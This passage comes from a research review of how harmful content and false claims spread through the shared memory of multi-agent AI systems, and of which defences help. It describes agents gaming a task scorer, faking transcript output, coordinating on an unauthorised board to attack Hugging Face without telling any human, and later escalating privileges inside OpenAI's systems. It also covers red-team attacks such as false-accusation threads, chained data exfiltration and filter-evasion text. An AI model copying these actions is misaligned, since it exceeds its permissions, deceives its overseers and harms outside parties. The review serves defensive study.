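The gap between one try and eight is less surprising than it sounds. An agent with a random 19% chance of being right on each try would be right at least once in eight independent tries about 81% of the time. Somebody who asks only once still gets a wrong answer in roughly four cases out of five. But the distinction matters for recovery, because a low score doesn't show whether the truth is still in the store, where a better search could find it. The researchers limit the claim to stores that never delete anything. A running summary, for example,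 can lose a correct statement for good.

A falling danger rate is also ambiguous, because it may not reflect recovery. A group may behave safely in round three because the search happened not to return the harmful plan, but the plan is still in the store and a later task could retrieve it.

### When self-correction works

An agent needs a reference to check its own work against. Xie and colleagues compared two checks against the planted claims. In one, each agent reviewed and revised its own message before sending it. In the other, software split each message into separate claims, compared them with confirmed facts and outside evidence, and sent false ones back for rewriting. On average, the finished work stayed free of the planted claim in 32% of runs with self-review and in 89–94% with the software check.

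When the false claim looked like company policy or an urgent security measure, self-review left the finished work clean in only 5–19% of runs with MetaGPT, 3–6% with AutoGen and under 1% with LangGraph. It did much better with plainly stated claims, but those rarely reached the finished work even without it. On LangGraph, self-review may have made things worse. About 27% of runs with a plain claim ended in corrupted work, compared with at most 12% on any kind of task in the earlier test without self-review.

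The likely reason is that an agent reviewing its own message has only the record that misled it. The outside check drew on a knowledge base that the researchers had built, so its success depends on someone having the right facts. The checker also needs the power to block messages or send them back. When the researchers removed that power, only 3.1% of runs ended clean, close to the 2.2% with no defence.

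Earlier research on single models points the same way. According to Wu and colleagues, some studies found that prompting a model to revise fails or even makes its reasoning worse, while others found gains under particular prompts and settings. One of the main differences between these studies is the feedback the model receives.

Another agent can supply the feedback. According to Wu and colleagues, Huang and colleagues found in 2025 that teams could cope better with a faulty member when agents challenged one another's outputs or an inspector reviewed the messages, and that the team's structure also mattered. But reviewers didn't reliably stop the false notice, and in Workerville, cautious colleagues didn't offset a hostile memory. An inspector is more likely to help if it can stop the work and can consult something outside the record, such as the original source or the user.

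Restarting an agent with a fresh context removes the history it would otherwise continue. The closest evidence on whether this helps comes from RogueHandoff-20, where agents carried out harmful jobs more often when they inherited them than when they were asked directly. This suggests that removing the history can prevent a lot of harm. But fresh agents still carried out 10–60% of the direct requests, excluding the modified Qwen model, so a reset helps most when it also removes the harmful goal.

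A memory store can also bring the goal back, as the saved notes did in Das and colleagues' experiment. In the epidemic account, a reset agent becomes susceptible again. None of these experiments clears the context of an agent that has begun to do harm and measures what it does next, so it is still unknown how well a reset works as a cure.

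## What has happened in running systems with many agents?

In July 2026, about 1,200 agents at OpenAI wrote to one another on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 calls it the first known case of an automated group of agents attacking without authorisation. The case shows that a shared record like this board can draw hundreds of agents into harmful work. But nobody ran the same agents without the board, so it's uncertain how much of the harm it caused.

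Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, give an independent account. They work for METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study the risks of AI, and spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 agent transcripts and the contents of the board. OpenAI set the scope of their work and could remove non-public information. Because the transcripts were so long, AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack, did most of the reading. Wijk and colleagues warn that the model often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about.

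### Impossible tasks and a place to write

OpenAI was measuring hacking ability with ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent must use a specified flaw in a program to retrieve a secret string. Each agent was supposed to work alone. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. As usual in these tests, OpenAI had switched off the filters that block dangerous hacking requests.

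Many of the tasks can't be solved as intended. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model in its tests, and that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. On 8 July, an agent stuck on an impossible task noticed that other agents were using the same internal software service, and left a request for help there. Any agent that looked in the right place could read the request and reply, so the service became a shared transcript.

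OpenAI had already erased one such board, in a service where agents had been leaving notes for one another since May. On 6 July, after their activity overloaded the service, OpenAI replaced it with an empty copy. Tests resumed the next day, and agents were exchanging messages again within about 20 hours. They couldn't read the old messages, but OpenAI had trained the research model while agents were using such channels, and its review found that training had reinforced the habit of using them. In most of the experiments described so far, the model stays the same and only the record changes. Here the tendency to build a shared record had probably become part of the model, so emptying the store didn't remove it.

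### How participation grew

Three hours after the first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. After six hours, 76 agents had posted 1,953. Growth slowed at this stage, when it should have sped up if each new member had recruited others. Most of the later growth came when OpenAI launched further batches of agents on 10 and 11 July. Agents also found the board by themselves while searching the service for ways to cheat, and a separate group had started a different board five hours earlier. The rise to 1,200 is therefore poor evidence of contagion and no basis for estimating the pass-on chance in the growth condition.

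The attack is better evidence. Until 11 July, most work on the board concerned ways to deceive the program that would score the tasks. Early that morning, an agent got data out of Hugging Face's systems, and a second agent did the same and posted the method. The share of the board's agents taking part in the attack rose from about 20% to over 90% that day. Wijk and colleagues counted 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began. Most of them had been doing something else, and over 90% joined, so new batches of agents can't explain this change.

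Some of them may have taken part only briefly, and the figure, like PsySafe's single PDR, can't show how many stopped.

An AI classifier sorted the reasons of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions or other agents' transcripts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
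| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Wijk and colleagues did not check these labels in detail. If the labels are roughly right, most agents joined without an assignment, after a post on the board made the attack look useful. The near-unanimity may be due as much to the agents' similarity as to the posts. Almost all the agents were copies of one model and many had the same problem, so they may have made the same choice when shown the same opportunity.

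Agents did put pressure on one another in other projects. Some experiments could ruin the run of the agent that performed them, so organisers looked for agents with little time left. One organiser told a reluctant agent that its result would "save hundreds". Another agent had most of its budget left and hesitated to end its run for an experiment, but agreed after others urged it to.

### What later agents took from earlier posts

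About ten hours after the board began, an agent arrived with the same task as the founder and a much larger budget. The founder sent it a file of notes. The newcomer reasoned that the founder had already inspected some source code, so it didn't need to do so itself. It then handed out hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those on the board while it was active. Of 30 agents picked at random, nine had received work that began with it, directly or through other agents. As in Xie and colleagues' star frameworks, one well-placed agent influenced a large share of the group.

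Agents also copied methods. On 9 July, an agent posted a ready-made package for faking part of its own transcript. At least 30 agents had faked something by the end of that day, and at least 96 by 13 July, all in small tests as far as the investigators could find. At least three agents seem to have faked output before that post, but their techniques didn't spread. One of the three stopped running seconds after it succeeded. The other two apparently posted no easy-to-use code, which Wijk and colleagues suggest may be why. Wu and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about complete actions and unfinished reasoning.

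The most consequential thing to spread was a mistaken belief that the scorer would check the agents' transcripts. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to calculate the secret strings without solving their tasks. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that the scorer would reject strings if the transcripts showed they were obtained that way. OpenAI's version apparently had no such check, so they could have submitted the strings and passed. The founder told its successor about the check as if it were established fact. Agents then spent days trying to get around it, and the attack on Hugging Face grew out of that effort, mainly as a search for clues about the scorer.

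The experiments mostly studied false claims and harmful conduct separately. In this case a false claim gave the agents a reason for harmful conduct.

Agents on the board did correct other errors. Some agents predicted when the system would next reset them, but the resets soon proved them wrong, and other agents posted the evidence. The supposed check was much harder to test, because scoring began only after an agent had submitted its answer and its run had ended. This fits the finding that self-correction works best when agents can compare their own record with something outside it.

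### Objections and the end of the attack

Agents often recognised in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." These agents recognised the harm and carried on, which is a problem for Zhang and colleagues' "self-reflection" explanation. But the two cases differ a lot. These agents were assigned to hack and ran on a model trained not to give up, so they may have seen breaking into one more system as an extension of the work.

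A few agents held back. One decided not to take part because it judged another agent's activity malicious. A second continued the attack but avoided restarting or deleting Hugging Face's machines. A third asked the board whether it should email the owner of a private dataset to request access. Another agent vetoed this as social engineering (manipulating a person to gain access), and the third agent dropped the idea.

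Wijk and colleagues quote the first agent's refusal from its private reasoning and don't mention a post about it. If it posted nothing, the other agents couldn't have read its refusal. The veto did appear on the board and stopped one email, but the attack went on.

No agent told a human. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered it. Some decided it wasn't their task, some had no obvious way to do it, and others took their concerns to the board, whose members were carrying out the attack.

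Activity dropped sharply on 12 July, when a large share of the agents, including all 11 of the attack's main coordinators, stopped at the same moment at about 01:30 UTC. The investigators don't know why, but suspect that something outside the agents ended their runs. Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July. Some of those agents found that their access no longer worked and decided to wait until it came back. A reader looking at a graph of attack messages per hour could easily mistake the drop for an improvement in the agents' behaviour.

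The record also outlasted the agents that wrote it. On 19 July, in a separate test, agents running on a different internal model found material that the earlier agents had left in the shared service, which had in effect become a searchable store. They used the material to regain administrator rights over the service, then moved further into OpenAI's own systems.

### Would the agents have done this without the board?

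Some agents would certainly have broken rules without a board. In May, before any board existed, an agent with an impossible task tried on its own to get around its network restrictions. OpenAI also reports that attempts to probe and exploit the environment increased during one of the training runs behind the research model, partly because these attempts sometimes earned a reward.

The board let agents do some things that no lone agent could. An agent can't learn how the scorer works by submitting an answer, because submitting ends its run. But it can leave behind a program that reports to the board while the scorer runs. One agent did this, and the agents still running learned part of the command that started the scorer. Wijk and colleagues think several other achievements were also beyond a single agent, but they ran no experiment to check this.

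The data don't show how much the board added. The investigators found their main set of transcripts by searching for agents that had used the board, so the set leaves out most of the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI launched. Comparing agents that used the board with those that didn't would also be misleading, because agents with impossible tasks or more time to reason were more likely to find it. A fair test would need paired runs, with and without a shared place to write.

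The reports also don't give a danger rate by round. The agents started at different times, ran for anything from hours to days, and never took turns, so there were no rounds to compare. The nearest equivalent is the share of agents taking part in the attack each hour. Wu and colleagues, whose account of mutation, contagion and recovery was partly inspired by this incident, say the reports don't establish the incident's complete causal chain.

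### A public wiki as a message board

Agents have also used a site on the open internet, DSEWiki, in this way. Wu and colleagues summarise a reconstruction of its revision histories, which found about 18,000 posts from agents that described themselves as OpenAI systems. The agents exchanged answers and ways to get around restrictions. Wu and colleagues add that OpenAI has acknowledged its agents used a public wiki as a shared message board.

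This suggests that the behaviour doesn't depend on one badly isolated software service. It is weaker evidence about whether the behaviour grows, because we can't tell from a count of posts how many agents wrote them or whether reading the wiki changed what any of them did. It is also unclear how so many agents came to use the same site. They may have passed its address along some hidden channel, found it independently, or received it in their tasks.

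### Tests on a platform of more than 100 agents

The agents' cooperation at OpenAI was unplanned, whereas Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* describes deliberate attacks on a live internal platform where more than 100 agents each acted for a human. The agents ran on several OpenAI models, from GPT-4o to versions of GPT-5, and had weeks of accumulated history. A timer activated each agent every few minutes. They could post in a public forum, send private messages, trade goods and vote on one another's posts.

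In the test closest to shared memory, an attacker persuaded one agent to post a false warning about another, then nudged a few more to vote for it and add comments. The thread grew to 299 comments from 42 agents, with 108 written by the agent that posted the warning. As the thread grew, several agents added invented evidence, such as a claim that the accused agent had been "probing for access permissions".

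One agent objected, calling the thread "a vibes-based witch hunt", and received more downvotes than upvotes. On this platform, an agent with a low score loses access to some tools. A group that votes can therefore punish an objection as well as ignore it, so one dissenter is less likely to lead a recovery.

In another test, a single private message asked an agent to hand over its user's data and pass the request on. All six agents in the test group did so. The message then came back to the first agent and kept circulating for more than twelve minutes, until the agents reached the limits on their actions. With only six agents, the true chance of passing the message on could be as low as about 61%. The message also travelled privately from agent to agent, so the test gives little evidence about what happens when all agents read the same record.

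In a third test, three fake accounts vouched for one another. Microsoft Research reports that many agents accepted this as confirmation and disclosed private information. One also added the attacker's text to its own standing instructions, where it could affect everything the agent did afterwards. Others refused, and one remarked that "a chorus is not a credential." The researchers don't report what share refused or describe any comparison runs on the platform without the attacks.

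## What stops harmful content from building up?

The measures that worked best in the experiments dealt with a harmful message before it entered shared memory. The damage was harder to undo once a summary had incorporated the message or other agents had built on it. In the kettle team, the software could screen the owner's request before the planner read it, check the planner's proposal before adding it to the log, or clean the log's summary. The developer could also change the agents. If these measures failed, a supervisor could delete the proposal and isolate the planner.

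### Screening what agents read

Zhang and colleagues filtered the user's message, one of the two places where their attack text entered the group. They tried OpenAI's GPT-4 and Llama Guard, a Meta model trained to flag harmful content. GPT-4 caught the attack on 95.0% of dangerous tasks, and PDR on those tasks fell from 98.4% to 4.6%. It caught 16.7% on ordinary tasks, where the request was harmless and only the cruel character looked suspicious. Adding a short text written to get past the filter cut GPT-4's detection rates to 6.2% on dangerous tasks and zero on ordinary ones. Llama Guard caught 49.2% of attacks on dangerous tasks and 1.6% on ordinary ones. Both filters date from 2023, so these results are weak evidence of how well current filters would work.

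Even a better filter on user requests would miss what the agents write to one another. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of agents' own posts, so such a filter would not have stopped it.

Wang and colleagues also describe a filter that hides or rewrites hostile messages in the copy that an agent receives each time it reads the record. Their complete system includes this filter, but they do not test it alone, so its own contribution is unknown.

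### Cleaning messages before storage

In the forum experiment, the most effective single measure was to clean each message before the software stored it. Detoxify scores each new message, and if the score is above 0.5, the software either replaces the message with a placeholder or has a model rewrite it without the hostile language. The next agent reads the message and the summariser summarises it only after this step.

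The table compares this with the other defences. The mean shift measures how much more toxic the ordinary agents' replies became, and the SPG measures the part of the effect hidden by clean-looking summaries.

| Defence | GPT-4o mini, mean shift | GPT-4o mini, SPG | Llama 3.1 8B, mean shift | Llama 3.1 8B, SPG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.168 | 0.140 | 0.130 | 0.015 |
| Filter on agents' outputs | – | – | 0.061 | 0.014 |
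| Placeholder before storage | 0.003 | 0.0004 | – | – |
| Rewriting before storage | 0.007 | 0.0006 | 0.031 | 0.005 |
| Hostile messages kept out of the summary | 0.041 | 0.103 | – | – |
| Finished summary rewritten | 0.024 | 0.086 | 0.081 | 0.003 |
| Model retrained | – | – | 0.061 | 0.009 |
| Messages and summary rewritten | – | – | 0.011 | 0.001 |
| Complete system | – | – | 0.006 | 0.001 |

With GPT-4o mini, the placeholder cut the SPG from 0.140 to 0.0004. Early cleaning works because the insult is still easy to recognise. In the published examples, the hostile messages scored above 0.9 and the summaries made from them scored below 0.5.

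The figures near zero may be slightly too low. With the placeholder, at least one later reply in twenty still scored 0.26 or more, and those replies alone would produce a mean shift of about 0.012, four times the reported one. Even so, the reduction is large. The method also relies on a classifier being able to recognise harm in a single message.

The Llama test is weak evidence that the output filter fails, because there was little to remove. The SPG fell only from 0.015 to 0.014, but the starting value has a standard error of 0.008, so it is less than two standard errors from zero. Wang and colleagues also describe the filter in two conflicting ways. In the main text, it acts on finished replies and leaves the contaminated record alone, but in an appendix, it replaces hostile messages before they enter the transcript or the summary. The appendix version would be the same as the placeholder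 method, which worked very well with GPT-4o mini. If the main text is right, the small change is unsurprising, because hiding a bad reply from users doesn't stop the next agent from reading it.

### Tracking where each claim came from

The software check that kept most finished work free of planted false claims also acts on messages before other agents read them. Xie and colleagues call it a genealogy-based governance layer because it records where each claim came from.

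GPT-4o mini splits an outgoing message into separate claims, and a small language model then compares each one with the claims that the layer has already confirmed. A claim that follows from them is marked green and passes, but a single claim that contradicts them is marked red and blocks the whole message. The sender gets the message back with the conflicting evidence and an instruction to rewrite it. After a fixed number of failed attempts, the layer drops the red claims and releases the rest so the work can continue.

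All other claims are yellow. The fastest mode passes them on with a warning label, the balanced mode looks up those from influential agents, such as one that combines the others' work, and the strict mode looks up all of them. Suppose the kettle team's planner gives a wrong address for the customer list. The claim is red if the confirmed record contains the right address and yellow if the record contains no address. In the fastest mode, the coder receives the yellow claim with a warning.

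The layer also stores who made each claim, when, and which other claims support or contradict it. An investigator can use these records to trace a false claim back to the agent that introduced it. The same history can be rebuilt from the logs of a system that never ran the layer.

In the fastest mode, the layer kept the planted claim out of the finished work in 89% of runs, averaged over three frameworks and three ways of stating the claim. The other modes averaged 93% and 94%. Some individual results were much lower, such as 58.3% for the fastest mode on LangGraph when the claim was presented as company policy. Excluding the plainly stated claims, which seldom got through anyway, the fastest mode averaged about 86%.

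This protection uses many more tokens and takes longer than running without a defence. For each clean and usable result, the fastest mode used about 21,000 tokens and 150 seconds, and the strict mode about 58,000 tokens and 218 seconds. An undefended run used about 7,400 tokens and 41 seconds. The version that couldn't block messages used about 35,000 tokens and protected almost nothing.

Two rival guards, one checking whole messages and the other checking which agent could pass work to which, kept the planted claim out of 79% and 76% of runs respectively. But only 11% and 16% of runs ended with a clean, usable result. In most of the others, the guard had evidently stopped the work along with the error.

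The genealogy layer checks whether claims agree with the facts and the task's requirements, so it offers less protection against harmful plans. For example, "We will post two hundred reviews from invented buyers" accurately describes what the planner intends, so the layer would flag it only if the confirmed record included a rule against fake reviews.

An agent can also check for planted content without a list of confirmed facts, but it needs a clean context to do so reliably. Wang, who ran the four-stage pipeline experiment, compared several ways of checking. When models reviewed their own output in the contaminated context, contamination fell by up to 45% for some models, didn't change for GPT-4o mini and rose by 14% for Claude Sonnet 4. When a separate call to the model checked the output without that context, contamination fell in all eight models tested, by 20% to 79% (median 36.5%).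 Each rate comes from about 20 runs, so the smallest falls amount to one or two runs.

Comparing outputs with reference answers made before the contamination worked better still, and left at most 10% of runs contaminated in seven of the eight models. The same kind of check at each handover in the pipeline blocked all the contamination. The methods that cleaned up one agent at a time didn't stop the spread, because nothing checked what passed between agents. Developers seldom have clean reference answers for new work, though, and Wang treats these results as an upper limit.

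### Cleaning the finished summary

With GPT-4o mini, rewriting the finished summary left the SPG at 0.086, and a rule meant to keep hostile messages out of the summary left it at 0.103. Wang and colleagues conclude that cleaning the summary is too late, because the summariser has already put the hostility into neutral words.

The rewriting seems to have done even less than this, judging by their own figures. The software rewrites a summary only if it scores above 0.5, and no summary did in the undefended runs, so the rule should never have applied. Yet the mean shift fell from 0.168 to 0.024, so something else must have differed between the runs. The most likely explanation is that agents in the defended runs read only the summary and not the previous message. Undefended agents that read only the summary had an SPG of 0.097, close to the 0.086 and 0.103 with the two defences.

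If that is right, neither defence had a measurable effect with GPT-4o mini, and the apparent fall from 0.140 comes from comparing different set-ups. This supports the advice to clean messages first, but rewriting summaries could still be useful. A rule that rewrote every summary, whatever its score, might do much better than one that rewrites only some of them.

Rewriting the summary seemed to work better with Llama, where the SPG fell from 0.015 to 0.003, but this drop is hard to interpret because the starting value was so small. The mean shift fell only to 0.081, compared with 0.031 when the software rewrote the messages.

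### Changing the agents

Retraining a model can make it less likely to copy the tone of a hostile conversation. Wang and colleagues did this with direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of replies, one preferred to the other. They took each pair from two matching runs of the forum experiment, and preferred the reply the agent wrote in the constructive discussion to the one it wrote in the hostile discussion. During training, they gave the model the hostile discussion as context for both replies, so it learned to reply calmly even after reading insults.

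Training used about 4,000 pairs and took six hours on one graphics processor. By itself, it roughly halved Llama's mean shift, from 0.130 to 0.061. It also roughly halved the shift that remained after the software had cleaned the messages, the summaries or both. Retraining therefore seems to add to the effect of cleaning, and may reduce some of the hostility that cleaning misses. It requires access to the model's parameters, which users of most commercial models don't have.

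Developers can also change an agent's instructions. In PsySafe, a "doctor" agent gave every agent the personality questionnaire before it acted. If an agent's score was too high, the doctor rewrote its standing instructions and retested it until the score was low enough. Under the combined attack, this kept JDR at 0% on ordinary tasks in all three rounds, and at 3.0% or less on dangerous tasks. PDR was 21.6% on ordinary tasks and 26.2% on dangerous ones, compared with nearly 100% without a defence.

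The doctor succeeded partly because the researchers had put half of the attack in the instructions that the doctor rewrote. The new instructions must have done more than remove that half, though, because the attack through the user's message alone had been enough to corrupt both agents on many ordinary tasks. A personality test is unlikely to help when agents have no planted personality. Zhang and colleagues note that agents with safe scores on the test sometimes behaved dangerously.

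A third way to change an agent is to give it a useful memory. In *Multi-Agent Security Tax*, Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues (2025) simulated a research laboratory with seven agents and sent one of them an instruction to sabotage the laboratory. The instruction could then spread through the agents' messages. As a defence, they gave every agent a "vaccine", an invented first memory of refusing a malicious message on an unrelated subject. In the "active" version, the agent also remembered warning its colleagues.

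| Defence | Runs without sabotage |
|---|---|
| None | 76.7% |
| Instruction to beware of suspicious messages | 87.2% |
| Instruction to resist them actively | 87.8% |
| Memory of refusing | 83.3% |
| Memory of refusing and warning others | 90.0% |

Each figure covers 180 runs, 36 for each of five OpenAI models from 2023 and 2024. The improvement from 76.7% to 90.0% is too large to be due to chance. But the best memory beat the best instruction by only four runs, so this evidence gives little reason to prefer either. GPT-4o mini was an exception. The memory of a simple refusal left it at 50.0%, the same as with no defence, while the memory of refusing and warning others raised it to 86.1%.

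These results suggest that a record of refusal can draw agents towards refusing, just as a harmful record can draw them into harm.

### Acting after harm has entered the record

With PsySafe's "police" critic in the group, JDR on ordinary tasks fell from 41.6% in round one to 15.0% in round three. Without the critic, it fell from 50.0% to 45.0%. On dangerous tasks, JDR fell from 38.4% to 4.6% with the critic and from 38.4% to 21.5% without it. PDR didn't change, because the critic responds to a dangerous message only after an agent has written it. The dangerous text also stays in the transcript, next to the criticism. These results come from GPT-3.5 Turbo on the small task set, so the fall on ordinary tasks with the critic is from 25 tasks to 9.

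A supervisor can also remove the agent that causes the harm. *MedSentry* (Chen, Zhen and colleagues, 2025) tested this with groups of five GPT-4o agents that answered harmful medical requests. It replaced one agent with a malicious one, which invented sources and data and claimed agreement that didn't exist. A judge model scored the groups' answers from 0 to 90 on medical ethics.

One defence adds an agent that gives the others a ten-item personality test and watches those with high scores. It isolates an agent only after that agent has written something clearly dangerous, such as fabricated data. If the group shares a pool of messages, the isolated agent can no longer write to the pool, and the software deletes all its earlier messages.

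After one round, the malicious agent had lowered the shared-pool group's average score from 76.0 to about 69. The defence raised it back to 76.0 according to the text, but the percentages given beside that figure imply 74.2. The group whose agents talked to one another directly, with no leader or pool, lost less than 3% of its score under the same attack.

The default experiment has a single round, and the defence monitors only that round. When Chen and colleagues let the discussion continue, both the damage from the attack and the benefit of the defence grew. In groups with a leader, the attack lowered the score by 6.0% after one round and 17.2% after three. The defence raised the attacked group's score by 4.1% after one round and 17.2% after three, leaving it 2–3% below an unattacked group both times. A one-round test would have made the attack look mild and the defence look barely useful.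 In the shared pool, the damage peaked in round two (13.8%) and then eased slightly, but the defence helped most in round three (19.4%).

Some of these gains are larger than the damage the attack caused. Among agents that talked directly, the attack never lowered scores by more than about 3%, but by round three the defence had raised them by 8.2%, so the defence must have done more than remove the malicious agent's influence. Perhaps adding an agent that watches for ethical violations also makes the honest agents more careful.

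Cleaning up an agent that has already absorbed planted content was less successful. Wang tested six repair methods and measured drift, meaning how far an agent's behaviour departed from its uncontaminated behaviour. The best, which combined several techniques, cut drift by 47.2%, from 0.101 to 0.053. A hard reset cut it by 33.4%, and the worst method by 0.7%. Each result comes from nine trials, so the order of the methods is uncertain, but none came close to removing the drift. A reset may miss some contaminated material, since Wang's contamination can sit in the agent's list of tools as well as in its conversation.

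### What the defences cost

Defences that make agents more suspicious can also make them less cooperative. Peigné and colleagues gave agents unusual but harmless instructions in 5,400 trials and found that agents with defences tended to follow them less often. The pattern was clearer in some models than in others, and the safest agents were often the least willing to help. In the kettle team, a reviewer given strong warnings might reject the fake reviews and also reject an honest plan to e-mail customers.

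Unusual requests are a demanding test, so the loss in everyday work may be smaller. The researchers also added the defences to agents that already had a history without them, assuming these agents would behave like ones that had the defences from the start. They argue that a developer who tests a defence only against attacks won't notice this loss.

The loss of useful memory is the least understood drawback of these defences. None of these experiments gives a figure for how much useful information the defences removed. Wang and colleagues include conversation quality in their aim but don't report a measure of it. Wang withdrew his figures on how well agents did their tasks after repair, because the released data lacked the counts behind them. Some losses are still predictable. Deleting everything an isolated agent wrote also deletes its correct contributions, and clearing a store removes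 the sound procedures that made some agents safer in MemEvoBench.

Rewriting a message probably removes less useful content than deleting it, because a rewrite can cut the insult and keep the argument. In the forum experiment, the difference in safety was negligible, with an SPG of 0.0006 for rewriting and 0.0004 for the placeholder.

Defences can also act on agents that have done nothing wrong. PsySafe's doctor treated agents until they scored below 20 on the questionnaire, but AutoGen's agents averaged 31–33 when nobody had attacked them. By that standard, the doctor would have rewritten the instructions of most agents that had not been attacked. Zhang and colleagues report results for the doctor only under attack, so its effect on normal work is unknown.

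Simple detectors can mistake a correction for the error it corrects. In Wang's tests with false facts, a keyword detector flagged 83% of the cases that a model judge considered clean. A reply explaining that the capital of France is Paris, not Lyon, can be flagged because it contains the word "Lyon". In shared memory, a filter with this fault would delete messages that could help a group recover. If it searched the kettle team's log for "invented buyers", it would remove the reviewer's objection but might miss the planner's proposal if the planner had called them "sample customers".
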